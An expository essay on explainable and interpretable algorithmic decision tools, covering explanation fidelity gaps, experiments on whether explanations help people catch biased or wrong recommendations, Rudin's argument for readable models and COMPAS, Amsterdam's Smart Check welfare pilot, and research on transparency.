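A defendant or borrower can use an explanation in these ways only if it is accurate in their case. Explanations are not perfectly faithful, and they can be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this through fidelity, the rate at which a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the tool it explains. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, covering income, law students, intensive care patients and reoffending, and explained these models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate.

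The largest gap was in LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Of five racial groups, the one with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. That figure may partly reflect chance, because it is the worst result among several groups, some of them small. The income data had only two groups, men and women, but the fidelity of LIME's explanations still differed by 20.6 points. On the reoffending data, the gaps were mostly under 3 points. SHAP had no gap when it used every input, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few inputs, as people often do to make an explanation readable. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

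Unequal fidelity can make a biased tool look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

surrogate's parity gap − tool's parity gap = mean error in group A − mean error in group B

where the error is the surrogate's output minus the tool's. Suppose a tool approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, while its surrogate approves 60% of each. The surrogate's mean error is −0.10 in group A and +0.10 in group B. It therefore shows no gap at all, when the tool's gap is 20 points. An auditor can avoid this mistake by measuring the gap from the tool's own decisions.

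Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out in this formula. If a surrogate wrongly approves 10 people in group B and wrongly refuses 10 others, its approval rate for the group will still be correct, but 20 people could receive misleading explanations.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried retraining the explanatory models to serve the groups more equally, which reduced some gaps but not others. They also simulated an admissions officer who uses a model's predictions and explanations to choose law students. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly about men and women. They estimated that unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year. They based the simulation's assumptions about how people respond to explanations on experiments with a different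 task.

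## Do people who are shown explanations catch unfair or wrong decisions?

Other researchers have tested explanations on real people, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer. In a typical experiment, participants see cases with a tool's recommendation for each, and some also see explanations. All participants make the final decisions themselves, and the researchers count how often they follow the tool when it is right and when it is wrong.

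These experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude towards the tool, and perceived fairness is an opinion of how the tool decides. Whether the final decisions are fair depends on what happens to applicants, so a survey of the people deciding cannot establish it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also distinguish trust from reliance, which means following the tool. A loan officer who distrusts a tool may still follow it because she is short of time.

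### Catching a large error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

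The two-input model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. These weights worked well for ordinary apartments, but they valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked this out, yet in the first experiment, people who saw them corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. On a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

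The result was much the same when the researchers cut the prices to a tenth, closer to typical US prices. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and showing the weights made no difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the weights again did worse when there was no warning, but the warning essentially removed this disadvantage.

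These participants were not property experts, and they received a flat fee regardless of accuracy. Clinicians, who know their subject better, also had trouble with a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the predictions they saw came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

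| Help from a model | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they helped.

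Some of the explanations should have aroused suspicion. They highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In one case described by Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the model had clearly highlighted features outside the lungs.

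Having a low opinion of a tool also does little to protect people from its mistakes. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts thought less of a model's advice than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

### Noticing unfairness

Prices and diagnoses have correct answers, but people often disagree about fairness. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to rate predictions of reoffending from a simple model trained on the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs. Half of them saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. Each participant rated six predictions for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7 and saw one of four styles of explanation:

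- the weight of each input;
- the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome;
- counterfactuals that changed one detail at a time;
- the outcomes of identical or very similar past defendants.

The researchers chose two of the six defendants because changing only their race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these predictions less fair than the others. The difference was larger with the last two explanation styles, which concern the individual case, than with the first two, which describe the model or its data as a whole.

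An explanation that race had changed the outcome lowered fairness ratings only among people who already objected to using race. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral input did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. People who already trusted machine learning also tended to rate predictions as fairer when they saw the weights.

Dodge and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they could compare explanation styles but not show that any style was better than no explanation. They also made the problem easier to find than it would be in a random sample. Race alone would have reversed the prediction for only 23 of the 1,015 defendants they could draw on, so about one in 44 randomly chosen explanations would expose the problem.

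### Correcting unfairness

Someone who notices that a tool uses gender still has to work out which of its recommendations are wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. All participants saw the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones followed gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

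One group saw no explanations. Another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlighted words that predicted gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The explanations came from applying LIME to two real models that made the same prediction for each of the 14 biographies.

Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the tool than those who saw job words, but were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job words and 58.0% with the gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Perceived fairness differed much more, with participants rating the tool 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they saw job words and 2.54 when they saw gendered words.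 Participants who thought the tool least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest.

Even so, the gendered words made the final errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Gendered words cut the gap from about 19 points to 10, while job words widened it.

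Errors can become more equal between women and men without becoming fewer. Suppose the tool labels ten women as teachers, but five are professors. A reviewer who suspects bias overrides four of the ten labels at random. On average, she corrects two professors and mislabels two teachers. The total number of errors stays at five, but the number of female professors labelled as teachers falls from five to three. In the experiment, the gap between women and men also narrowed because participants mistook more of the male professors for teachers.

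Naming gender had the opposite effect on decisions in a lending experiment by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 350 lay people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Most of each borrower's details came from real loans, but the researchers invented a gender or university. They arranged the data so that women had repaid less often than men, and a model trained on these data learned the difference. Some participants saw each borrower's gender. Others saw the university instead, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender.

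Each participant judged ten borrowers, five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, an impact ratio of 0.67. The researchers then told all participants that the model had approved women less often, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Afterward, everyone judged ten more borrowers.

The table shows the average changes. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

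| Change | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Women approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations that include gender | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Adding explanations that include university | (+0.11) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, without explanations | −0.42 | (+8 points) | (+0.06) |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with explanations | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

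Participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than participants who saw none, whether the explanations named gender or only the university. They recognised the tool as unfair only when the explanations named gender. Disclosure helped participants who had explanations, but mostly by undoing the explanations' effect. Participants with both explanations and disclosure did not make significantly more equal decisions than participants with neither.

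Whether the participants' decisions became less fair depends on the measure. Goyal and colleagues judged fairness by approval rates. But explanations also raised the decisions' estimated accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university, because women in the altered data were less likely to repay. Someone who cared only about accurate predictions would count the same change as an improvement.

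The two experiments may have had different results because the loan explanations gave more reasons besides gender. In the biographies, people in the gendered group saw little support for the tool's recommendation except words associated with gender. The loan explanations also listed ordinary reasons, such as occupation and the size of the loan, so a participant could object to the use of gender and still find reason to agree with the refusal. Neither experiment tested this possibility.

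### Why explanations can mislead

Explanations can encourage overreliance, which means following a tool when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that gave no information about the tool produced about as much trust as real ones.

People also tend to approve of decisions that look reasonable. In the lending experiment, participants without explanations relied on their own opinions of a university, and one dismissed a college as not particularly prestigious. Some participants who saw explanations adopted the model's rating instead, and one wrote of a mixed college that "the university is listed as a good one". Another participant, even after learning of the bias, reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

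Goyal and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after they no longer had the model's predictions or explanations.

Explanations can also draw attention away from the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their participants were too busy with the weights to notice the three bathrooms. They also considered anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the weights guessed its inflated price more accurately, so they started from a higher number. But they still did worse in the fourth experiment, where the researchers dropped this step, so anchoring can't be the whole reason.

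### Where explanations helped

Explanations have improved people's accuracy in some experiments, but accuracy can rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a clerk follows it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 62 cases right, 56 by following the tool and 6 by overriding it. If explanations persuade her to raise that rate to 90%, she gets 74 right, 72 by following the tool and 2 by overriding it. Her accuracy rises by 12 points, but she catches only 2 of the tool's 20 errors instead of 6.

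In general, if a tool is right on a fraction q of such cases and explanations raise the rate of following it by d, regardless of whether it is right, then

change in accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

If explanations make people agree with a tool more often, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy improves on average whenever the tool is right more than half the time. An experiment in which the tool is always right therefore counts all extra agreement as an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the tool's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

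If the tool is already persuasive, explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, which had 118 participants, counterfactual explanations received higher ratings than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these ratings do not measure whether people made better decisions.

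Broader reviews are similarly discouraging. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-study which implied that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. They also mention an exception, in which explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments have generally not confirmed that explanations help people follow a tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), however, finds some experiments in which a person and a tool together outperformed either alone.

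An explanation is probably most useful when it lets someone check the answer. If a tool flags a benefit claim because the claimant gave two different addresses, an official can compare the two forms. But if the tool reports that postcode contributed −0.25 to a score, she has nothing to compare the number with. Checking also takes effort, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that people can use explanations to verify a tool's decisions only if they engage with them sufficiently.

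Besides the explanation, the designs that reduced harm gave people a warning about the strange floor plan in the apartment experiment and a disclosure of which colleges were associated with women in the lending experiment. Someone had to know about the problem before writing either one.

Finding such problems is an auditor's job, but these experiments tested lay people and clinicians who judged one case at a time. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants spent less than a minute on each biography, whereas an auditor can take longer, compare many cases and query the tool again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were in a position similar to an auditor's when they designed their experiments. They read the model's weights, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this fault, which many of their participants then missed.

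## Would a model that people can read remove the problem?

The researchers who ran the apartment experiments found the pricing model's fault by reading its weights. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read this way, instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

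### Why Rudin rejects explanations

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first in every possible case, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with a credit model on about 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether she is in that 10%.

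This argument works well against LIME and global surrogates, which imitate the model. It is weaker against SHAP values and counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of one decision without reproducing the model. The refused man in the loan example would have been approved with an income of 1.0. But Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

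Her other reasons are practical. A judge often knows something that a risk score leaves out. COMPAS, for instance, does not factor in how serious the current charge is, and a judge who could read the formula would see the need to allow for it separately.

Typing errors are also more likely in long questionnaires. COMPAS collects more than 130 items about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The company that makes COMPAS, now called equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items concern defendants' needs and do not affect the risk score. The violence score can use at most 26 items, so at the same error rate, up to 23% of questionnaires would contain an error in a relevant item. With five relevant items, the figure would be 5%.

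### What a readable model looks like

An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model from the Broward County records:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

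It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so it uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. On these data it found the best list in under a minute.

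A points score works like the traditional credit scorecard. One that Rudin helped develop predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives a point to anyone released between the ages of 18 and 24 and a point for having at least two prior arrests, with further points for a longer record and for arrests under local ordinances. It deducts a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The risks in its table follow the formula

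risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73%. With the same record, someone released at 30 would score 1 (50%) and someone released at 40 would score 0 (27%).

Points are crude when an input's effect changes gradually. An additive model has a curve for each input, and an applicant's score is the sum of the curves' heights at her values. A lender could see from the income curve, for example, that extra income stops helping above a certain level. The model can have many inputs and still be readable, because a person can examine one curve at a time.

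### The age curve in COMPAS

COMPAS may itself be an additive model. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of it from the outside.

The company's practitioner guide gave a formula for the violence score in which age had a fixed negative weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. The researchers understood the general score to work the same way. They plotted defendants' unrounded scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. Most of these belonged to people with no criminal record, for whom the other inputs should add little or nothing, so the lowest scores should have shown the effect of age alone.

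The lowest scores formed a curve when they should have formed a straight line. Each year of age lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after 50. Ageing from 20 to 30 therefore lowered it by about 0.56, while ageing from 55 to 65 lowered it by only about 0.21.

This matters because ProPublica had reported that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal record. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, so an analysis that models the effect of age incorrectly can wrongly attribute that effect to race. Rudin and colleagues think this happened in ProPublica's analysis. They subtracted their age curve from the score and used a random forest to predict the remainder. Adding race as an input reduced the typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends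 on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal record.

That conclusion is also uncertain. The researchers had no data on defendants' education, work or drug use, which COMPAS takes into account, and they could not check their curve against the one COMPAS uses. Both they and ProPublica had to guess at information the company could have published.

The company replied that the formula in its guide was a "clearly informal description", according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). The company also said that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to the scoring process, but defendants do not have that access. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after someone entered wrong information about him. He could identify the error but could not prove that it had changed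 his score. A published table of points would have let him prove it.

Publication would not have made the scores equal. Rudin and colleagues tried a very simple rule, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones, because more of the Black defendants were young. People can see exactly how this rule works and still disagree about whether it is fair. But they would be arguing about whether age should count, which is a clearer question than what COMPAS does.

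### What readability costs

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, contrary to common belief, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

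COMPAS is the best-known test of the claim. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The two-input model was right about 67% of the time and COMPAS about 65%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A version with seven inputs did no better, at 66.6%, and the two-input model was about as biased as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

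equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had not tested their model on an independent sample. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a similar result, 68% for a simple statistical model and 65% for COMPAS, but it used the same Florida data and so does not answer the objection.

These figures are good evidence that Florida's courts did not need a secret formula, but weaker evidence about complicated models in general, because COMPAS is not a complicated model. Experts designed it, and the company describes it as a logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues cite other studies in which powerful machine-learning methods also failed to beat simple rules at predicting reoffending, but that may be because reoffending is hard to predict from such records. In ProPublica's data, guessing that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 55% of the time, and all these models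 improve on that guess by only 10 to 13 percentage points. A complicated model might outperform readable ones on more informative data, as a neural network did on the pneumonia records.

A lender can find out whether a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one by building both and comparing them on its own data. Rudin proposes that regulators forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems the more practical rule, since it would show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses in each case. For example, if a readable credit model were one percentage point less accurate, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would make about 1,000 more mistakes annually. The lender could then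 weigh those mistakes against the faults its staff might catch by reading the model.

Rudin admits that readable models have other drawbacks. They take more computing and expert time to build, and few companies could charge for each use of a three-rule list that anyone can copy.

Readable models can lose a lot of accuracy on images. A single pixel means nothing, so a list of rules about pixels would be neither readable nor accurate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains here, but thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing them. For example, a model can use case-based reasoning, classifying an image by comparing it with earlier ones. A radiologist could then see which old X-rays the model considers similar to a new one. But if a neural network measured the similarity, she would still not know how, and the result might depend on the type of X-ray machine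 used.

Text presents a similar problem. The simplest readable model gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, so it gives the same score to "the analyst trained the manager" and "the manager trained the analyst". A language model can tell these apart, but nobody can follow its computation. An employer could reduce each CV to a few facts, such as years of experience, and score those with a readable model. But if a language model extracts the facts, part of the decision is opaque again.

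### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare applications suit readable models better, because most of the information is already in a table. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to choose which applications its investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of their applications. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

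The Dutch newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check together. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

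The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model that learns its curves from data. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city acknowledged that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

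Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
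| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had decided to judge fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, since a larger share of those flagged had done nothing wrong.

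The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 cases that needed investigating. Among people who didn't need investigating, each Western case counts as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25, so both groups again contribute 50. This makes the model less likely to treat proxies for nationality as signs of a faulty application.

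The correction worked on the old applications. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, although the gap in the table's last row grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

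### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications over several months, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first version's bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating.

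The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It states that the final evaluation found the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's decisions with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

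The city had some reason to call the bias test inconclusive, because the pilot was small. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the gap of 2.2 points would be within the margin of error of about 3.1. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, slightly more than the margin of about 4.1. Chance might therefore explain the difference, but the city could not assume that it did.

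Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low, probably because so many of the training cases had needed investigating. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

The project manager wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But the city had required that the model not discriminate, and could not be certain that the model met this requirement. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

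### What readability contributed

The model's openness did help people argue about it. When the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, the members could object to particular inputs. They said treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and the city removed age from the model. They also objected to the whole project. They thought so much profiling was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and changing the inputs could not have resolved that objection.

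But the city and the journalists found the bias by counting errors in each group, not by reading the model's curves, and they could have done the same with an opaque model. Rereading the curves during the pilot would not have helped either, because the corrected model had not changed. It treated the groups almost equally on the old applications and unequally on the new ones. The researchers who audited pymetrics also considered its models interpretable, and dozens of those models later showed adverse impact among real applicants.

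Defenders of Smart Check can fairly reply that finding the fault was a success. Amsterdam tested for bias, released its code when journalists asked, and stopped after a few months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model singled out vulnerable groups. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Compared with that, Amsterdam's failure was small and quickly discovered. But testing and disclosure deserve more of the credit than the model's readability, and some applicants still faced needless investigations during the pilot.

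Ending the pilot also returned the decision to caseworkers, who had shown biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept because the objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center's 2025 article.

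## Why does transparency in practice fall short of transparency as an ideal?

Even an organisation as open as Amsterdam's city government decides what to disclose, when and to whom.

Few people object to transparency in principle. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. They think people like the word itself because they habitually talk about knowing as if it were seeing. This metaphor makes it easy to assume that anyone who can look into an organisation will understand it.

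Heike Felzmann, Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, Christoph Lutz and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, who work in ethics, law and internet research, have written two papers on why that assumption fails.

### The person who reads the notice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data transparently. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, divide this duty into two parts. Prospective transparency means informing people before a decision. A lender, for example, tells applicants who will process their data, for how long and why, and how its system generally reaches decisions. Retrospective transparency, which audits mainly depend on, lets someone trace afterwards how and why the lender refused a particular applicant.

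The law can be read as resting on the idea of informed consent, in which a person receives information, weighs it against her own values, and freely agrees or refuses. In practice, companies offer a privacy policy and a box to tick. Genuine consent would require a company to adapt the information to the person, avoid pressing her to agree, and help her understand and reflect. Even trained professionals who meet people face to face find this difficult.

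A job applicant may understand that software will score her CV but still have no real choice, because refusing means giving up her chance at the job. Felzmann and colleagues describe a similar problem for customers of Google, Apple and Amazon, whose services depend on one another so much that refusing one may make the rest work badly. Some people never see a notice or agree to anything, such as a visitor whose voice is picked up by someone else's Amazon Echo.

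### What users made of more information

Felzmann and colleagues also collected 11 studies, published between 2000 and 2018, of how transparency affects a system's users. The results vary widely, as these eight show.

| System | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Film recommendations | More acceptance, but no effect on users' performance |
| Music recommendations | More satisfaction and confidence |
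| Art recommendations | Somewhat more acceptance, but no effect on trust |
| Activity recognition | Better understanding, trust and performance when the system explained why it did or did not act |
| Peer grading in an online course | Low trust when users got a lot of information and the result violated their expectations |
| Environmental phone app | More trust, but no greater sense of control |
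| Online advertising | Unease if explanations were too vague or too specific, and more trust if they were in between |
| Facebook's news feed | More awareness of the algorithm, but little effect on whether users thought it correct |

Felzmann and colleagues conclude that, from the user's point of view, there is no clear practical case for making intelligent systems more transparent. This is a good reason not to promise companies that openness will win them trust, but it is weaker evidence against openness itself. Most of the studies took place in the United States, and most of the outcomes were attitudes. Users ought to trust a tool that works badly less once they know more about it, so a fall in trust may mean that the information helped them judge the tool correctly.

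### Disclosure as performance

Felzmann and colleagues, following the organisational researchers Albu and Flyverbom, contrast a view of disclosure as the release of facts that outsiders can check with a view of it as a performance, in which an organisation chooses what to show and what impression to make. As they read it in 2019, Google's privacy policy gave abundant and partly user-friendly detail about the kinds of data the company collected, but little about its purposes beyond general statements about improving the user's experience. Such a policy could be entirely true and still leave a reader with no idea what the company does with the data.

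Disclosing a large amount of data can also conceal information. Google and Facebook let users download the data the companies hold on them, but the files may be too big and too badly formatted for most people to understand. Larsson and Heintz cite a warning, from a study of US data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), that transparency rules might create only "an illusion of reform".

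Felzmann and colleagues therefore propose a relational account of transparency, in which disclosure is communication between a provider and a user. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that disclosure is valuable partly because it reassures the user that the provider is not deceiving or coercing her. A company that opens itself to questions signals that it is willing to answer for its actions. The user should judge that signal against the company's wider record, including whether it tells the truth and exploits people who depend on it.

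A signal of this sort is informative only if untrustworthy companies are less likely to send it. Suppose half of all hiring vendors are trustworthy, and that 90% of those and 80% of the others publish a statement of principles. A vendor that publishes one then has a 53% chance of being trustworthy, barely above the initial 50%. Suppose instead that 60% of the trustworthy vendors and 10% of the others let independent auditors publish whatever they find. A vendor that agrees to this has an 86% chance of being trustworthy. Felzmann and colleagues say that users need outside systems of accountability, such as regulators, and that without clear rules and enforcement users are left to work out for themselves whom to believe.

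### Virtue, relation and system

In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) consider how organisations should address what they call a tension between "transparency as a normative ideal and its translation to practical application". They begin with three perspectives on transparency from Albert Meijer, a scholar of public administration. As a virtue, transparency is a habit of openness, regardless of who is watching. As a relation, it holds between those who disclose information and those who receive it, so it matters what the recipients understand. As a system, it includes the surrounding institutions, such as regulators and an organisation's internal rules.

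A lender that published all its model's weights would show transparency as a virtue. Transparency as a relation would still fail if applicants could not understand the weights, and transparency as a system would fail if nobody had the power to order a change.

Felzmann and colleagues use these perspectives to explain why information often fails to bring the benefits people expect, such as trust. Freedom of information laws have frequently not raised citizens' trust in government, and have sometimes lowered it. Experiments in South Korea and the Netherlands had mixed and partly negative results.

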